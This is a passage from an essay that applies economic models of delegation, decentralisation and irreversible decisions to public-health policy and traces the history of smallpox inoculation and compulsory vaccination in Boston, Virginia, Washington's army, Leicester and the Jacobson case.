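The authority also has to be able to measure what it pays for, and each additional unit must have roughly the same effect on other people. Vaccination against a contagious disease doesn't meet the second condition, because an extra vaccination prevents almost no infections once coverage has passed the elimination threshold. An authority that wants to reach that threshold but doesn't know how parents will respond to a payment may prefer to require the vaccine. Dual-use tools are even harder to handle with payments or charges, because the harm depends on who uses them. A charge on every copy of a program that finds software flaws would deter some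 of the volunteers who repair software, but a criminal who expected to make a lot of money would pay it.

### When the centre can vary its policy

An authority that knew every town's needs and cared about all towns equally could set the best level of public goods for each, so it would always do at least as well as local choice. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, asked what happens when a legislature makes the central decision, with each member answering to one district and all districts sharing the cost.

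Suppose the two towns split all costs equally, s is 5, and the marsh town's representative controls the decision. She cares only about her own town, which pays half of every bill, so she chooses 26 for the marsh town and 10 for the hill town, when 18 and 12 would be best. The total loss is 34, which is worse than letting the towns decide (25) and much worse than setting a single level for both (9). If the hill town's representative were in control, she would choose 14 for her own town and 10 for the marsh town, with the same total loss. A rule that everyone must get the same level may therefore be worth keeping even though it fits nobody well, because it stops whoever is in power from favouring her own district.

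In a more cooperative legislature, where representatives give weight to each other's wishes, voters have a reason to elect people who are keener on spending than they are themselves, since other districts will help to pay. This leads to too much spending everywhere. So in Besley and Coate's analysis, unlike Oates's, two identical districts can be better off deciding separately if they don't affect each other much.

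Large external effects reduce the conflict. If s were 10, the marsh town's representative would want the hill town well protected for the sake of her own voters. The total loss would be 9, compared with 100 if each town decided for itself. Besley and Coate thus come close to Oates's conclusion that central decisions are better when external effects are large and needs are similar. But in their account the harm from central decisions comes from politics, so it depends on how the central body decides.

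Towns may also compete for employers by relaxing their safety rules, which would make local protection too weak even if no hazard crossed a border. Oates looked for evidence of this from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental powers to the states. None of the few studies he found showed a fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality, and there were some signs that states had become stricter.

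It is also unclear whether local officials are more honest than central ones. Lockwood cites Treisman (2000), who found more corruption in federal countries, and Fisman and Gatti (2002), who found less corruption where local governments did more of the spending.

### Leaving the decision to someone who knows more

An authority often works with an expert who understands the tool better than it does but has slightly different aims. It can ask the expert for advice and then decide, or let the expert decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the authority should let the expert decide if the difference in their aims is small enough relative to the authority's uncertainty.

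When an authority keeps control, the expert knows it will adjust his advice for his bias. This limits what he can credibly tell it, even though it could always follow the advice. Suppose a ministry has to decide how much to raise a town's levee. As far as it knows, any increase from 0 to 100 centimetres is equally likely to be right. The town's engineer knows the right figure but always wants 10 centimetres more, because he doesn't worry about the far bank. Suppose also that the ministry's loss is the square of the error.

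If the ministry ignores the engineer, its best choice is 50, with an average loss of 833. If it lets him decide, he always chooses 10 centimetres too much, and the loss is 100. If it asks him for the figure, he has a reason to exaggerate, so it can't take his answer literally. The most he can credibly report is whether the right increase is below or above 30 centimetres. The ministry then chooses 15 or 65, the middle of the range he reports. When the right figure is exactly 30, the engineer wants 40, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie. The ministry's average loss is 308, about three times the loss from letting him decide.

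If the engineer wanted 30 centimetres too much, letting him decide would give the ministry a loss of 900, and the ministry would do better to choose 50 centimetres without consulting him. Deciding without him becomes better once the difference exceeds about 29 centimetres.

Dessein found that keeping a veto over a delegated decision usually makes the authority worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. An engineer who fears a veto will presumably propose whatever the ministry is likely to accept, so the levee will reflect less of what he knows about the river.

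Dessein's result requires the authority to know how the expert's aims differ from its own. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that if it doesn't, keeping control and asking for advice can be better than delegating. In the example, suppose the engineer is equally likely to want 10 or 40 centimetres too much. If he were certain to want the average, 25 centimetres too much, the ministry would do better to let him decide. But the loss is the square of the error, so the uncertainty raises the expected loss to 850, and the ministry does better to keep the decision. This case seems more realistic for a company that sells a safety tool, since outsiders can rarely tell how far its hopes for sales have affected its judgement about safety.

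### Who really decides

A law can give an authority the final say without giving it much influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority who knows little about the choice will approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

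Suppose a minister has a 20% chance of finding out which of several flood plans is best for the country, and a town's engineer has a 60% chance of finding out which is best for the town. The minister chooses the plan herself in 20% of cases. In another 48%, only the engineer knows enough to choose, and she approves the engineer's plan. In the remaining 32%, neither knows enough to act. The minister has all the formal authority, but the engineer has real authority more than twice as often as she does.

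Whether she should give up her formal authority depends partly on how much harder the engineer would then work. Suppose his favourite plan is worth on average 70% as much to her as her own favourite. If she keeps the last word, she can expect 54% of the value of her favourite plan. If she hands the decision over and he works no harder than before, this falls to 50%, because he now gets his way even when she knows of a plan that is better for her. But he may well work harder once she can't overrule him. If his chance of finding his best plan rises to 90%, she can expect 65%.

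Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority while the formal rules stay the same. The superior may have too much to supervise or too little time before the decision is due, or several superiors may be able to intervene only if they all agree. A safety agency can easily face all of these conditions. If it has two weeks to assess an AI model and most of its evidence comes from the developer's own tests, the developer may in effect be making the decision. More engineers might help the agency a lot more than a stronger veto, which would have little effect.

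### Decisions that cannot be undone

All of these comparisons treat the decision as happening once, with the knowledge available at the time. But decision-makers can often wait and find out more. Waiting is worth more when the decision can't be undone, because someone who waits can still go ahead later.

Suppose a new safety tool could be used for the next ten years. There is a 60% chance that it does 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance that it does 10 units of harm. A year's trial would show which. If nobody can withdraw the tool after its release, releasing it now is worth 20 units on average (60% of 100, minus 40% of 100), which is better than never releasing it. But waiting a year and releasing it only if the trial shows it does good is worth 54 (60% of 90). Economists call the extra 34 an option value, since it comes from keeping a choice open.

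If the authority could withdraw the tool, it could release it now and stop after a year if it proved harmful. This option is worth 56, slightly more than waiting. Since the tool and the odds are the same, the answer changed only because the authority can reverse its decision.

Who should decide also depends on whether a release can be reversed. If a tool can be withdrawn and its effects stay local, one town can try it and the others can learn from the result, an advantage of local choice that Oates's theorem leaves out. But if the release is permanent and the effects spread, the first town to try the tool exposes everyone to its effects, and because of the unilateralist's curse, that town is likely to have been too optimistic. A central authority can make everyone wait for a trial, but only if it has power over everyone who could release the tool.

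Waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn more about the tool. If the year passes without a trial, the tool's expected value falls from 20 to 18. In this example, even a trial with only a 6% chance of exposing a harmful tool would justify the year's delay.

Waiting also harms people when the tool would have protected them. A later release can't undo what happens to those who fall ill or lose their homes in the meantime, so a delay is partly irreversible too. The victims of a delay are also harder to identify than the victims of a bad release, and an authority that worries about blame may give too little weight to people harmed by waiting.

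In the example, delay lost little because the benefits were spread evenly over ten years. During an epidemic, most of the benefit might come at once. If 70 of a good tool's total benefit of 100 came in the first year, waiting would be worth only 18. Releasing the tool immediately would then be better, even with a 40% chance that it was harmful and no way to take it back.

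## What happened when towns, colonies and an army had to decide on smallpox inoculation?

In the summer of 1721, with smallpox already spreading through Boston, a few people wanted to try inoculation, a new kind of protection that could also make the epidemic worse. A doctor cut the arm or leg of a healthy person and put in matter from the sores of someone who had smallpox. This usually caused a mild case, followed by lifelong immunity. But the patient had real smallpox and for several weeks could pass it on to others, who faced the full risk of death. Jenner's vaccine, made from the much milder cowpox, did not arrive until the 1790s.

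The historian Andrew Wehrman, writing in the Sun Journal, estimates that inoculation killed between 1% and 2% of patients, while smallpox caught naturally killed 15% to 30%. Inoculation could also harm other people. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, an 1811 letter to a medical journal, reports that in 1796 a doctor inoculated a child whose parents kept a shop in a small court. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight died. The writer was trying to prove that inoculated patients were infectious, so he probably picked one of the worst cases he knew.

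### Boston in 1721

The minister Cotton Mather had learned of inoculation from Onesimus, an enslaved man who had undergone it in Africa as a child or young man. When smallpox reached Boston, Mather's ally Zabdiel Boylston tried it. According to Indiana University Libraries' *British Colonial America*, Boylston's first patients, on 26 June, were his own son, along with a man he enslaved and that man's son.

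The physician William Douglass led the opposition. In the National Humanities Center's *Inoculate for Smallpox?*, a collection of texts from the dispute, he complains that Boylston had hardly any experience of smallpox and warns that patients might later develop ulcers or lose the use of their limbs. Others objected on religious grounds. John Williams called inoculation a delusion of the devil, and a letter signed "Frank Scammony" argued that a healthy person had no business seeing a doctor.

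The same letter also raised the question of who would answer for the deaths if an inoculated man infected his neighbours and some of them died. Mather's best-known reply was that nobody should sit still while the house next door was on fire. This is a good argument for protecting yourself, but it doesn't address the danger that inoculation could pose to others. Boylston's supporters also don't seem to have worried much about isolating patients. Benjamin Colman, another minister, described patients sitting up in their chairs with friends smiling around them, but did not mention whether those friends had already had smallpox, which would have protected them.

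Boylston kept careful records. James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reports 6 deaths among 282 people inoculated (2.1%) and 844 deaths among 5,759 people who caught the disease naturally (14.7%). Opponents later complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health. That may have widened the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

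The comparison also assumes that everyone would otherwise have caught smallpox. At these death rates, inoculation reduced a person's own risk of dying only if their chance of catching the disease was above about one in seven. Up to 60% of the people in a colonial port might fall ill in an epidemic, so most Bostonians without immunity would have benefited, but a farmer a day's ride from the nearest case might not have.

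None of these figures show how many people caught smallpox from Boylston's patients. Inoculation may have infected some people who would otherwise have escaped, but it can't have been the main cause of the epidemic. A house-to-house count published in early October 1721 found that 2,757 people had fallen ill, while an account by inoculation's supporters at the end of that month put the number inoculated at a little over sixty. These counts also weigh against Douglass's claim that inoculation had greatly sped up the epidemic. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* (1811) repeats his main evidence, which was that the previous epidemic, nineteen years earlier, had taken ten to twelve months to pass through the town and had killed fewer than 400 people. But after nineteen years of births, many more people could catch the disease. When smallpox returned in 1730, Douglass offered inoculation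 to his own patients.

### Inoculating everyone at once

Boston gradually developed rules for deciding when to allow inoculation. Households had to report cases to the selectmen, the town's elected officers, who isolated the sick and kept watch on their families and neighbours. Wehrman writes that when 20 households had the disease, a town meeting voted on whether to declare an epidemic and shut down Boston. In 1764, the town allowed inoculation only between 13 March and 20 April.

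This timing made sense. While there were only a few cases, isolation could still stop the outbreak, and each inoculated patient was a new source of infection. Once the disease had spread to many houses, one more source made less difference, and people without immunity were likely to catch it anyway.

The town could remove most of the remaining danger by inoculating everyone at the same time, known as a general inoculation. An inoculated patient is a danger only to people who aren't immune, and if they are all being inoculated too, there is almost nobody left to infect. In the London-style court of 1796, with its eighteen known cases, inoculating everybody together at a 2% death rate would have given about a 70% chance that nobody died.

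A general inoculation also dealt with the pressure that one person's inoculation put on others. Unlike vaccination in the vaccination game, inoculation gave neighbours a stronger reason to be inoculated too, because it put them in more danger for the first few weeks. Families who could pay the fee and stay at home for weeks could get inoculated, but poor families often couldn't. Boston therefore paid doctors to inoculate the poor during its general inoculations of 1752 and 1764.

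The table's counts for four epidemics come from the James Lind Library for 1721, GBH News for 1752, US Deadly Events' *1763, Dec-July 1764 — Smallpox Epidemic, Boston (170) & Cambridge (6)* for 1764 and Wehrman for 1792.

| Year | Natural cases | Deaths among them | People inoculated | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1721 | 5,759 | 844 (15%) | 282 | 6 (2%) |
| 1752 | 5,567 | 514 (9%) | 2,109 | 31 (1.5%) |
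| 1764 | 699 | 124 (18%) | nearly 5,000 | 46 (1%) |
| 1792 | 232 | 33 (14%) | 9,152 | 165 (2%) |

Inoculated people made up about 5% of all smallpox cases in 1721 and almost 98% in 1792. Over the same period, total deaths fell from 850 to 198, even though the town had grown. Other causes, such as immunity from earlier epidemics, may explain some of the fall. The first general inoculation, in 1752, did much less to prevent natural cases, presumably because the disease had already spread too far. The method also left people outside the town at risk. The 1764 epidemic spread to Cambridge, where 38 people caught smallpox naturally.

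Boston's last decision on the list was its most bitterly disputed. In August 1792, newspapers estimated that at least 10,000 people, about half the population, had no immunity. Merchants opposed a general inoculation because it would close the city just before the autumn trading season. The town meeting, where women and the poorest men had no vote, at first agreed with them. Some of the leading opponents had already protected their own families. Captain James Prince had sent his family to be inoculated privately while he argued against a general inoculation.

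People also doubted the figures, which mattered because the town based its decision on the number of infected households. William Cooper, the town clerk, reported the number of cases, but he had spoken against a shutdown, and letters to the newspapers accused him of undercounting. A similar dispute had broken out in 1775, when Bostonians learned that the British governor, Thomas Gage, had isolated 38 smallpox cases on a ship without telling the selectmen.

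As the outbreak grew, the city's leaders relented. The general inoculation began on 28 August, and Cooper declared the city free of infection on 8 October.

Wehrman's own figures suggest that the shutdown saved at most about 1,100 lives, not the thousands he claims. If all 9,384 people who were inoculated or infected had caught smallpox naturally, and had died at the same rate as that year's natural cases, there would have been about 1,330 deaths. There were 198. The saving would be smaller if some people would have escaped infection. The merchants' position also had some basis, since fewer people would have died without the general inoculation if isolation could have kept the outbreak below about 1,400 cases. But the merchants mostly argued about trade, and many of the people a mistake would have harmed could not vote.

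### The Marblehead hospital

In October 1773, four wealthy merchants in Marblehead, a fishing port north of Boston, were in a dispute over their new inoculation hospital, Essex Hospital. It stood on Cat Island, which should have made it easier to keep infectious patients away from the town.

However, the patients kept breaking quarantine, according to *Castle Pox*, an undergraduate thesis on the dispute (Blake, 2020). Most of them were wealthy people from elsewhere, while the fishermen of Marblehead, few of whom could afford to use the hospital, faced the risk of an epidemic. Several months of riots followed. On the night of 26 January 1774, a group of fishermen and sailors rowed out to the island, covered the hospital in tar and burned it down. Blake writes that its overseers were still inside. Later, a crowd broke into a jail to free men arrested for rioting.

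Wehrman told GBH News that the rioters wanted inoculation for themselves. Blake thinks that the broken quarantine and the exclusion of local people both drove the riots. These complaints called for different remedies. Stricter isolation would have protected the fishermen from the patients but left them just as exposed to the next ship that arrived with smallpox. Free or cheap inoculation would have answered the complaint about exclusion, but somebody would have had to pay for it. Burning the hospital removed the immediate danger but also destroyed a place where the town might later have inoculated everyone.

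The owners thought they were acting for the good of the town, and they may have been partly right, since each person who became immune could no longer spread smallpox. But so many patients came from elsewhere that the benefit to Marblehead was small, and a careless patient could still infect people in the town.

### Virginia's licences

Inoculation also led to violence in Virginia, where crowds in Norfolk attacked houses connected with it in 1768 and 1769. The colony's legislature then passed an act that took effect on 1 September 1770. The text in USGenWeb's *Laws of Virginia, November 1769* sets up a system of licences, although historians sometimes list Virginia among the colonies that banned inoculation.

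Anyone who thought their family was in immediate danger of catching smallpox could apply to the county sheriff or the town's mayor for a licence to inoculate. The sheriff or mayor had to convene the local magistrates at once. The magistrates considered the family's need and the danger to the neighbourhood, and a majority could grant the licence, attach conditions to it or refuse it. The penalty was £100 for inoculating without a licence or breaking its conditions, and £1,000 for bringing smallpox matter into the colony to inoculate people.

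Half of each fine went to the informer and half to the parish poor, which gave neighbours, the people most at risk, a reason to watch for secret inoculations. A sheriff or mayor who refused to call a meeting, or delayed it unreasonably, had to pay the applicant £100. The legislature evidently worried that local officials would protect themselves by doing nothing.

Under the act, the colony set the penalties and procedure, and magistrates who knew the place decided each case. Unlike a uniform ban, this meant they could refuse inoculation in a county with scattered farms and no smallpox but allow it in a port where the disease had reached the next street. The drawback was that a family had to wait until the danger was immediate, and by then it might be too late.

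The legislature was strict because Virginians otherwise had little to fear from smallpox, so inoculation exposed neighbours to a disease they would probably never have encountered. The physician Adams argued the opposite about London in *Arguments against Interfering with Small-Pox Inoculation*, because he thought everybody there was exposed to smallpox anyway. If he was right, an inoculated Londoner mostly infected people who would have caught it from someone else. Adams conceded that the rich had become careless about smallpox once inoculation freed them from fear of it.

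People could avoid a local ban on inoculation by travelling. Philadelphia permitted inoculation and, according to Indiana University Libraries, attracted patients whose own governments had forbidden it. Benjamin Franklin helped fund a society there that inoculated the poor for free. Bans elsewhere therefore mainly restrained people who couldn't afford the journey.

### Washington's army

George Washington had survived smallpox at nineteen, so he was immune when he took command of the Continental Army in 1775, but most of his soldiers were not. The King of Prussia Historical Society's *George Washington and the First Mass Military Inoculation* cites an estimate that fewer than a quarter of them had ever had the disease. Many British soldiers had caught it in childhood, and the British army routinely inoculated others, so an outbreak would hurt the Continental Army much more than the British.

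At first Washington relied on isolation. *George Washington and the First Mandatory Immunization* (Werther, 2021) describes a guarded smallpox hospital near Cambridge and an order that kept soldiers from fishing in the pond beside it. When the British left Boston in March 1776, Washington sent in a thousand men who were already immune.

Washington also forbade inoculation. On 26 May 1776, while his army awaited a British attack on New York, he ordered that any officer who had himself inoculated be dismissed and named in the newspapers as a traitor. Boston 1775's *Thereby prevent Inoculation amongst them* (2021) found no sign that the army punished any of the officers involved. It also notes that Washington's wife, Martha, was undergoing inoculation in Philadelphia at the time. He told his brother that she was doing well.

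These decisions were more consistent than they look. Martha Washington could stay indoors until she recovered, and her illness wouldn't weaken the army. A soldier who inoculated himself gained protection, but he could infect his whole camp and leave it short of men, so his commander had a good reason to stop him.

The ban did not stop smallpox. In Canada, some of the American troops trying to take Quebec inoculated themselves in secret and spread the disease further. General Benedict Arnold gave permission for inoculation on 16 May 1776, but his superior, General John Thomas, withdrew it the next day. Thomas, a doctor who had never had smallpox, died of it on 2 June. Shortly before the retreat, only about 1,000 of his 1,900 men had been fit for battle.

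Washington was still hesitating in January 1777. William Shippen, who ran the army's hospitals, wanted to inoculate recruits as they arrived. Washington replied on 28 January that the recruits had no change of clothes and would carry the infection to the rest of the army. On the same day he told General Horatio Gates that inoculating recruits could never be safe unless the whole army went through it, which was also the reasoning behind Boston's general inoculations.

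About a week later, on 5 February, he told Congress that he could no longer keep smallpox from spreading through the army and would inoculate both the troops with him and the new recruits. A draft of this letter shows that he still had doubts and would have preferred to stop the disease some other way. He sent Shippen the order on 6 February, which some histories give as 6 January because of a copyist's mistake.

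Washington had known for years that inoculation worked, but the army's circumstances had changed. Isolation was failing, so a ban no longer saved many soldiers from infection. The army was also in winter quarters, where losing men for the four weeks that inoculation took was less dangerous than during a campaign, and recruits could be inoculated before they joined the main force. Inoculating everyone at once was the safest way to prevent contagion, but it would leave the camp almost defenceless, so Washington kept the plan secret and had the work done in stages.

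The results of the army's inoculations are much less certain than the orders. In January 1778, Washington found that between 3,000 and 4,000 men at Valley Forge had never had smallpox and were still not inoculated, despite his instructions of the year before. He had them inoculated in the camp. Thacker, in *Disease in the Revolutionary War*, explains that inoculating them there risked an outbreak if isolation failed but kept the men close enough to fight in an emergency. The British never took advantage of the army's weakness in either winter. Campbell (2021), in *Public Health and History*, a student paper, gives a death rate of about 4 in 500, which is lower than in any of Boston's epidemics. Such a rate is possible for young men under medical supervision, but without a count from the army's own records it is only a rough indication.

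Later writers have claimed much more for the army's inoculation. Werther quotes a medical historian who thought it was of considerable importance in the outcome of the war. That is plausible, given what happened in Canada, but there is no similar army without inoculation to compare it with. Werther also calls it the first large state-sponsored immunization campaign in American history. That is true only if "state-sponsored" excludes town governments, because Boston had organised the inoculation of nearly 5,000 people thirteen years earlier.

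Washington's order applied to soldiers, but it also put civilians at risk. In April 1777, Thomas Smyth wrote to Maryland's governor on behalf of Chestertown, begging him to prevent the inoculation of soldiers there. Smyth warned of "the Calamities that must inevitably ensue" (Maryland State Archives, *Journal and Correspondence of the Maryland Council of Safety*). Connecticut's governor, Jonathan Trumbull, had once thought that inoculating troops might ruin the country. By February 1777 he was more worried about soldiers coming home with smallpox, who had already carried it into almost every town in his state. He expected this to stop once the army was free of the disease. Inoculating soldiers in Chestertown would therefore have endangered people there, while much of the benefit went to places like Connecticut.

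## Did compulsory vaccination do better than voluntary vaccination?

Inoculation had divided people in Boston and Marblehead because an inoculated person could infect their neighbors with smallpox. Jenner's vaccine removed that danger. A vaccinated person had only cowpox, which rarely passes from one person to another, so vaccination's effect on other people was mostly beneficial. The debate then shifted from whether towns should allow inoculation to whether governments should require vaccination.

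### England's vaccination acts

In 1840, Parliament banned the older practice of inoculation and offered free vaccination. It made vaccination compulsory in 1853, as *The Great Inoculator* in the London Review of Books notes, but gave nobody the job of enforcing it. Much stricter acts in 1867 and 1871 let parents who refused be fined repeatedly for the same child, and required each local board of guardians, the elected body that ran poor relief, to appoint a vaccination officer. According to Ross (1967), in *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889*, only four boards resisted between 1871 and 1876.

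The 1871 act came during an epidemic that killed about 42,000 people in England and Wales in two years. Leicester lost 346 people in 1872, although its medical officer said the town had attended carefully to vaccination. Ross thinks this apparent failure turned many people against the vaccine. But the law required only one vaccination, in infancy, and the protection faded. A health report for Tottenham District gives figures from five later epidemics. Among children under ten exposed to smallpox, 3% to 10% of the vaccinated caught it, compared with 35% to 68% of the unvaccinated. Among older people, 22% to 32% of the vaccinated caught it, compared with 48% to 58% of the unvaccinated. Germany began requiring a second vaccination for schoolchildren in 1874, but England never did.

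Leicester became the centre of resistance. Prosecutions there rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881, and 61 people went to prison between 1869 and 1884, many for refusing to pay a fine. Coverage still fell, from 84% of babies born in 1873 to 36% of those born in 1883. In March 1885, when delegates from more than fifty towns joined a protest in Leicester, The Times reported that over 5,000 people were facing summonses and that magistrates were hearing 45 cases a week. At that rate, the backlog would have taken more than two years to clear.

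Parliament had formal authority over vaccination, but the guardians had much of the real authority because they had to carry out the law. In 1886, Leicester's voters elected a board of guardians with a majority against compulsion. When the vaccination officer retired, the board refused to replace him, and the central government had to get a court order to force it to appoint one.

The Royal Commission on Vaccination spent seven years on the subject and heard 187 witnesses. Its final report, *A Report on Vaccination and Its Results*, found that vaccination protected people but recommended an exemption for parents who sincerely objected. Two members opposed the exemption and also wanted compulsory revaccination. Four others opposed all compulsion. Westminster's *Annual report upon the public health & sanitary condition* for 1896 includes their argument that keeping any compulsion would cause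 the same hostility as before. They thought it best to offer vaccination at home and let parents decide.

The Vaccination Act of 1898 followed the majority and let parents get a certificate of exemption from magistrates within four months of a child's birth. Vaccination rose in 1899. A report in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, a collection of local health reports, quotes the central authorities' explanation that the act had made vaccination easier to get. Vaccinators had also begun to use lymph from calves, which addressed the fear that lymph from another child's arm could pass on other diseases. Because these changes coincided with the exemption, nobody can tell how much each mattered. But weaker compulsion didn't prevent higher coverage when the service improved. Ross dates the end of compulsion to 1948.

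### Leicester's alternative

From 1877, Leicester tried to stop smallpox by finding and isolating every case. A local act of 1879 required householders and doctors to report the disease or face a fine of up to £10. When a report arrived, the health office telephoned the hospital for an ambulance, and an inspector went to the house. He urged the patient to go to the hospital and the rest of the household to enter quarantine nearby for 14 days. Officials disinfected the house, burned or steamed the clothing, and traced everyone the patient had met in the previous two weeks. Contacts who stayed at home got a daily visit.

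Leicester still used compulsion, but it applied to the few households that had smallpox and to their doctors, while the national law applied to every newborn. The clauses Ross quotes from the 1879 act deal only with reporting. He writes that the act made quarantine compulsory, but the Royal Commission on Vaccination found that the town had to persuade contacts to leave home, sometimes with compensation.

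Sources also conflict on how much Leicester relied on vaccination. The Commission reports that officials offered it to people in quarantine, but not many accepted. The physician James Glover, in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894), claims that the medical officer, inspectors, nurses and household contacts were all revaccinated, so that a ring of protected people surrounded each case. He had heard this from Leicester's medical officers. Even if few contacts agreed, revaccinated staff could work among patients without catching the disease.

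The method had its hardest test in 1892 and 1893, when homeless travellers brought smallpox into the town twelve times. The table compares the results with those of two other epidemics, using figures from the Commission and the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Holborn, Metropolitan Borough* (1901).

| Epidemic | Infant vaccination | All cases | Deaths among unvaccinated patients under ten |
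|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1887–88 | better than in most large towns | 6,088 | 100 of 228 (44%) |
| Leicester, 1892–93 | mostly abandoned | 357 | 15 of 107 (14%) |
| Gloucester, 1895–96 | neglected | 1,979 | 279 of 680 (41%) |

Opponents of vaccination could reasonably point out that Sheffield had about twice as many people as Leicester but seventeen times as many cases. But Sheffield had no compulsory reporting in 1887, and its main hospital was overcrowded and spread smallpox to the streets around it. Abandoning vaccination was clearly not enough to protect a town. Gloucester had let vaccination lapse, as Leicester had, and almost 5% of its people caught the disease, based on the population of 42,000 given in *An Object Lesson for Antivaccinists* (1896).

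The last column suggests that Leicester was also lucky. None of the children in it had been vaccinated, yet those in Sheffield and Gloucester were about three times as likely to die as those in Leicester. At Gloucester's death rate, 44 of Leicester's 107 unvaccinated young patients would have died instead of 15. The Commission noticed that the disease was unusually mild in Leicester even among people too old for the change in policy to have affected them.

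Many people in Leicester had also been vaccinated, since most of those over about fifteen were born while parents still obeyed the law. Some had survived smallpox in 1872. Vaccination elsewhere probably also reduced the number of infected travellers who arrived. Leicester's long quiet period before 1892, with only 17 smallpox deaths from 1877 to 1891, was not unusual. A witness in *Vaccination in the Light of the Royal British Commission* said that smallpox had been low in a very large number of towns.

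Comparisons within each town give better evidence for isolation. In 170 Leicester households where the first or only patient went to hospital, 9% of the other residents fell ill, compared with 33% in the 23 households where that patient stayed at home. Some of this gap may be because families who kept a patient at home differed in other ways. South Sheffield's first cases went straight to hospital in July and August 1887, and no more appeared until October. The hospital had no room that month, so patients stayed at home, and 25 households caught smallpox.

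Sheffield later introduced compulsory reporting and built a hospital four miles from the centre. When smallpox returned in 1892, it didn't spread widely. The town had kept up vaccination, and many people had been revaccinated or had become immune in the earlier epidemic. Isolation and vaccination appear to have worked well together, so treating them as rivals was probably a mistake. Leicester continued to have outbreaks, with 262 cases in the year to February 1905, according to *Small-Pox* (1905).

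### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

In 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered all residents to get vaccinated unless they had been vaccinated in the past five years. State law let local boards require this when they thought public health called for it. The law set a five-dollar fine for adults who refused and exempted children whom a doctor certified as unfit. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused to get vaccinated or pay the fine. He said that vaccination had made him seriously ill as a child and that one of his sons had also reacted badly.

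The US Supreme Court ruled against Jacobson in 1905, seven to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that constitutional liberty does not free a person from all restraint, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. Jacobson wanted to call experts who doubted the vaccine, but the Court held that choosing between medical theories was the legislature's job. Harlan also approved of letting a local board decide how to respond to an outbreak, since its members lived in the place affected and were presumably chosen for their competence. Virginia's inoculation act of 1769 had divided authority in a similar way, with the colony setting the rules and local magistrates judging the danger.

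The ruling required a measure to have a real connection with public health. The Court also suggested that it would protect an adult who could show that vaccination would seriously harm him, which Jacobson hadn't done. The law's only penalty was a fine, so the case did not establish that officials could vaccinate anyone by force.

Later courts sometimes went much further. In 1922, the Supreme Court let a Texas city keep unvaccinated children out of school even though there was no outbreak. In 1927, it cited Jacobson when it upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia had called "feeble-minded". Even people who think Cambridge was right should worry about this, because courts can keep applying a principle they accepted in an emergency after the emergency ends.

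Jacobson also concerned the powers of a state, which are broader than those of the federal government. In 2022, the Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require Covid vaccination or testing, ruling that Congress had not given the agency that issued it that power.

### Liberty and harm to others

The liberty objection starts from the idea that people should control what happens to their own bodies. Vaccines are safe for almost everyone but occasionally cause serious harm, and compulsion makes people accept that risk partly for the sake of strangers. KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* reports that the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, asked what authority he had "to tell you what you should put in your body".

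The usual reply comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against someone to prevent harm to others, but not for that person's own good. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan (2014) compares refusing vaccination with firing a gun into the air to celebrate. Most bullets hit nobody, but we still forbid the practice because bystanders haven't agreed to the risk. A critic can answer that the shooter creates a new danger, while an unvaccinated person has done nothing. But quarantine also restricts people who have done nothing wrong and may not be infected, and few object to it during a dangerous epidemic.

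The reply applies to some vaccines much better than others. It applies well to measles, which spreads easily and puts infants too young for the vaccine at risk. Tetanus comes from bacteria in soil and doesn't pass between people, so preventing harm to others can't justify a tetanus mandate. Covid vaccines fall in between, because they prevented severe illness better and for longer than they prevented transmission. Mill's argument also requires a government to consider milder measures. Leicester's record suggests that isolating patients was sometimes a milder option for smallpox, since people with smallpox usually become infectious only when they are visibly ill. Isolation would work much less well for measles, which spreads before the rash appears.

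### When free choice beats compulsion

Some economists reject universal compulsion without appealing to rights. Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator (1991), in *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations*, argue that letting people choose is strictly better than forcing everyone to get vaccinated, even though too few people choose vaccination. Taxes and subsidies can do better than either policy.

If a vaccine works perfectly, letting people choose whether to get it makes some people better off than compulsory vaccination would, and no one worse off. People who choose vaccination are equally well off either way, since the vaccine has the same drawbacks for them and they can't catch the disease. Those who decline could have had the vaccine but preferred the risk of infection, so they are better off with a choice.

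As an invented example, suppose infection costs a person 100, and an unvaccinated person's chance of infection equals the share of the population that is unvaccinated. The personal cost of vaccination, including side effects and inconvenience, is spread evenly across people from 0 to 100. If vaccination is voluntary, half the population gets vaccinated, and the average loss from vaccination and disease is 37.5. Making it compulsory raises the average loss to 50, because people with very high vaccination costs must be vaccinated too. The average loss is lowest, at 33.3, when two-thirds of people are vaccinated, and a payment of about 33 per vaccination achieves that coverage.

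The table adds a vaccine that is much easier to take, with personal costs between 0 and 10. It also shows what happens if 1% of people can't have this vaccine and the mandate exempts them. The payments move money between people, so they don't count as losses.

| Average loss per person | Free choice | Compulsion | Best payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly vaccine | 37.5 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Easy vaccine | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
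| Easy vaccine, 1% can't have it | 5.01 | 4.96 | 4.81 |

With the easy vaccine, voluntary vaccination still does better, but by less than 1%. Once a few people depend on others for protection, compulsory vaccination does better by about the same margin. So Brito and colleagues' result matters most when a vaccine is unpleasant or risky for many people, and it has little bearing on the measles vaccine.

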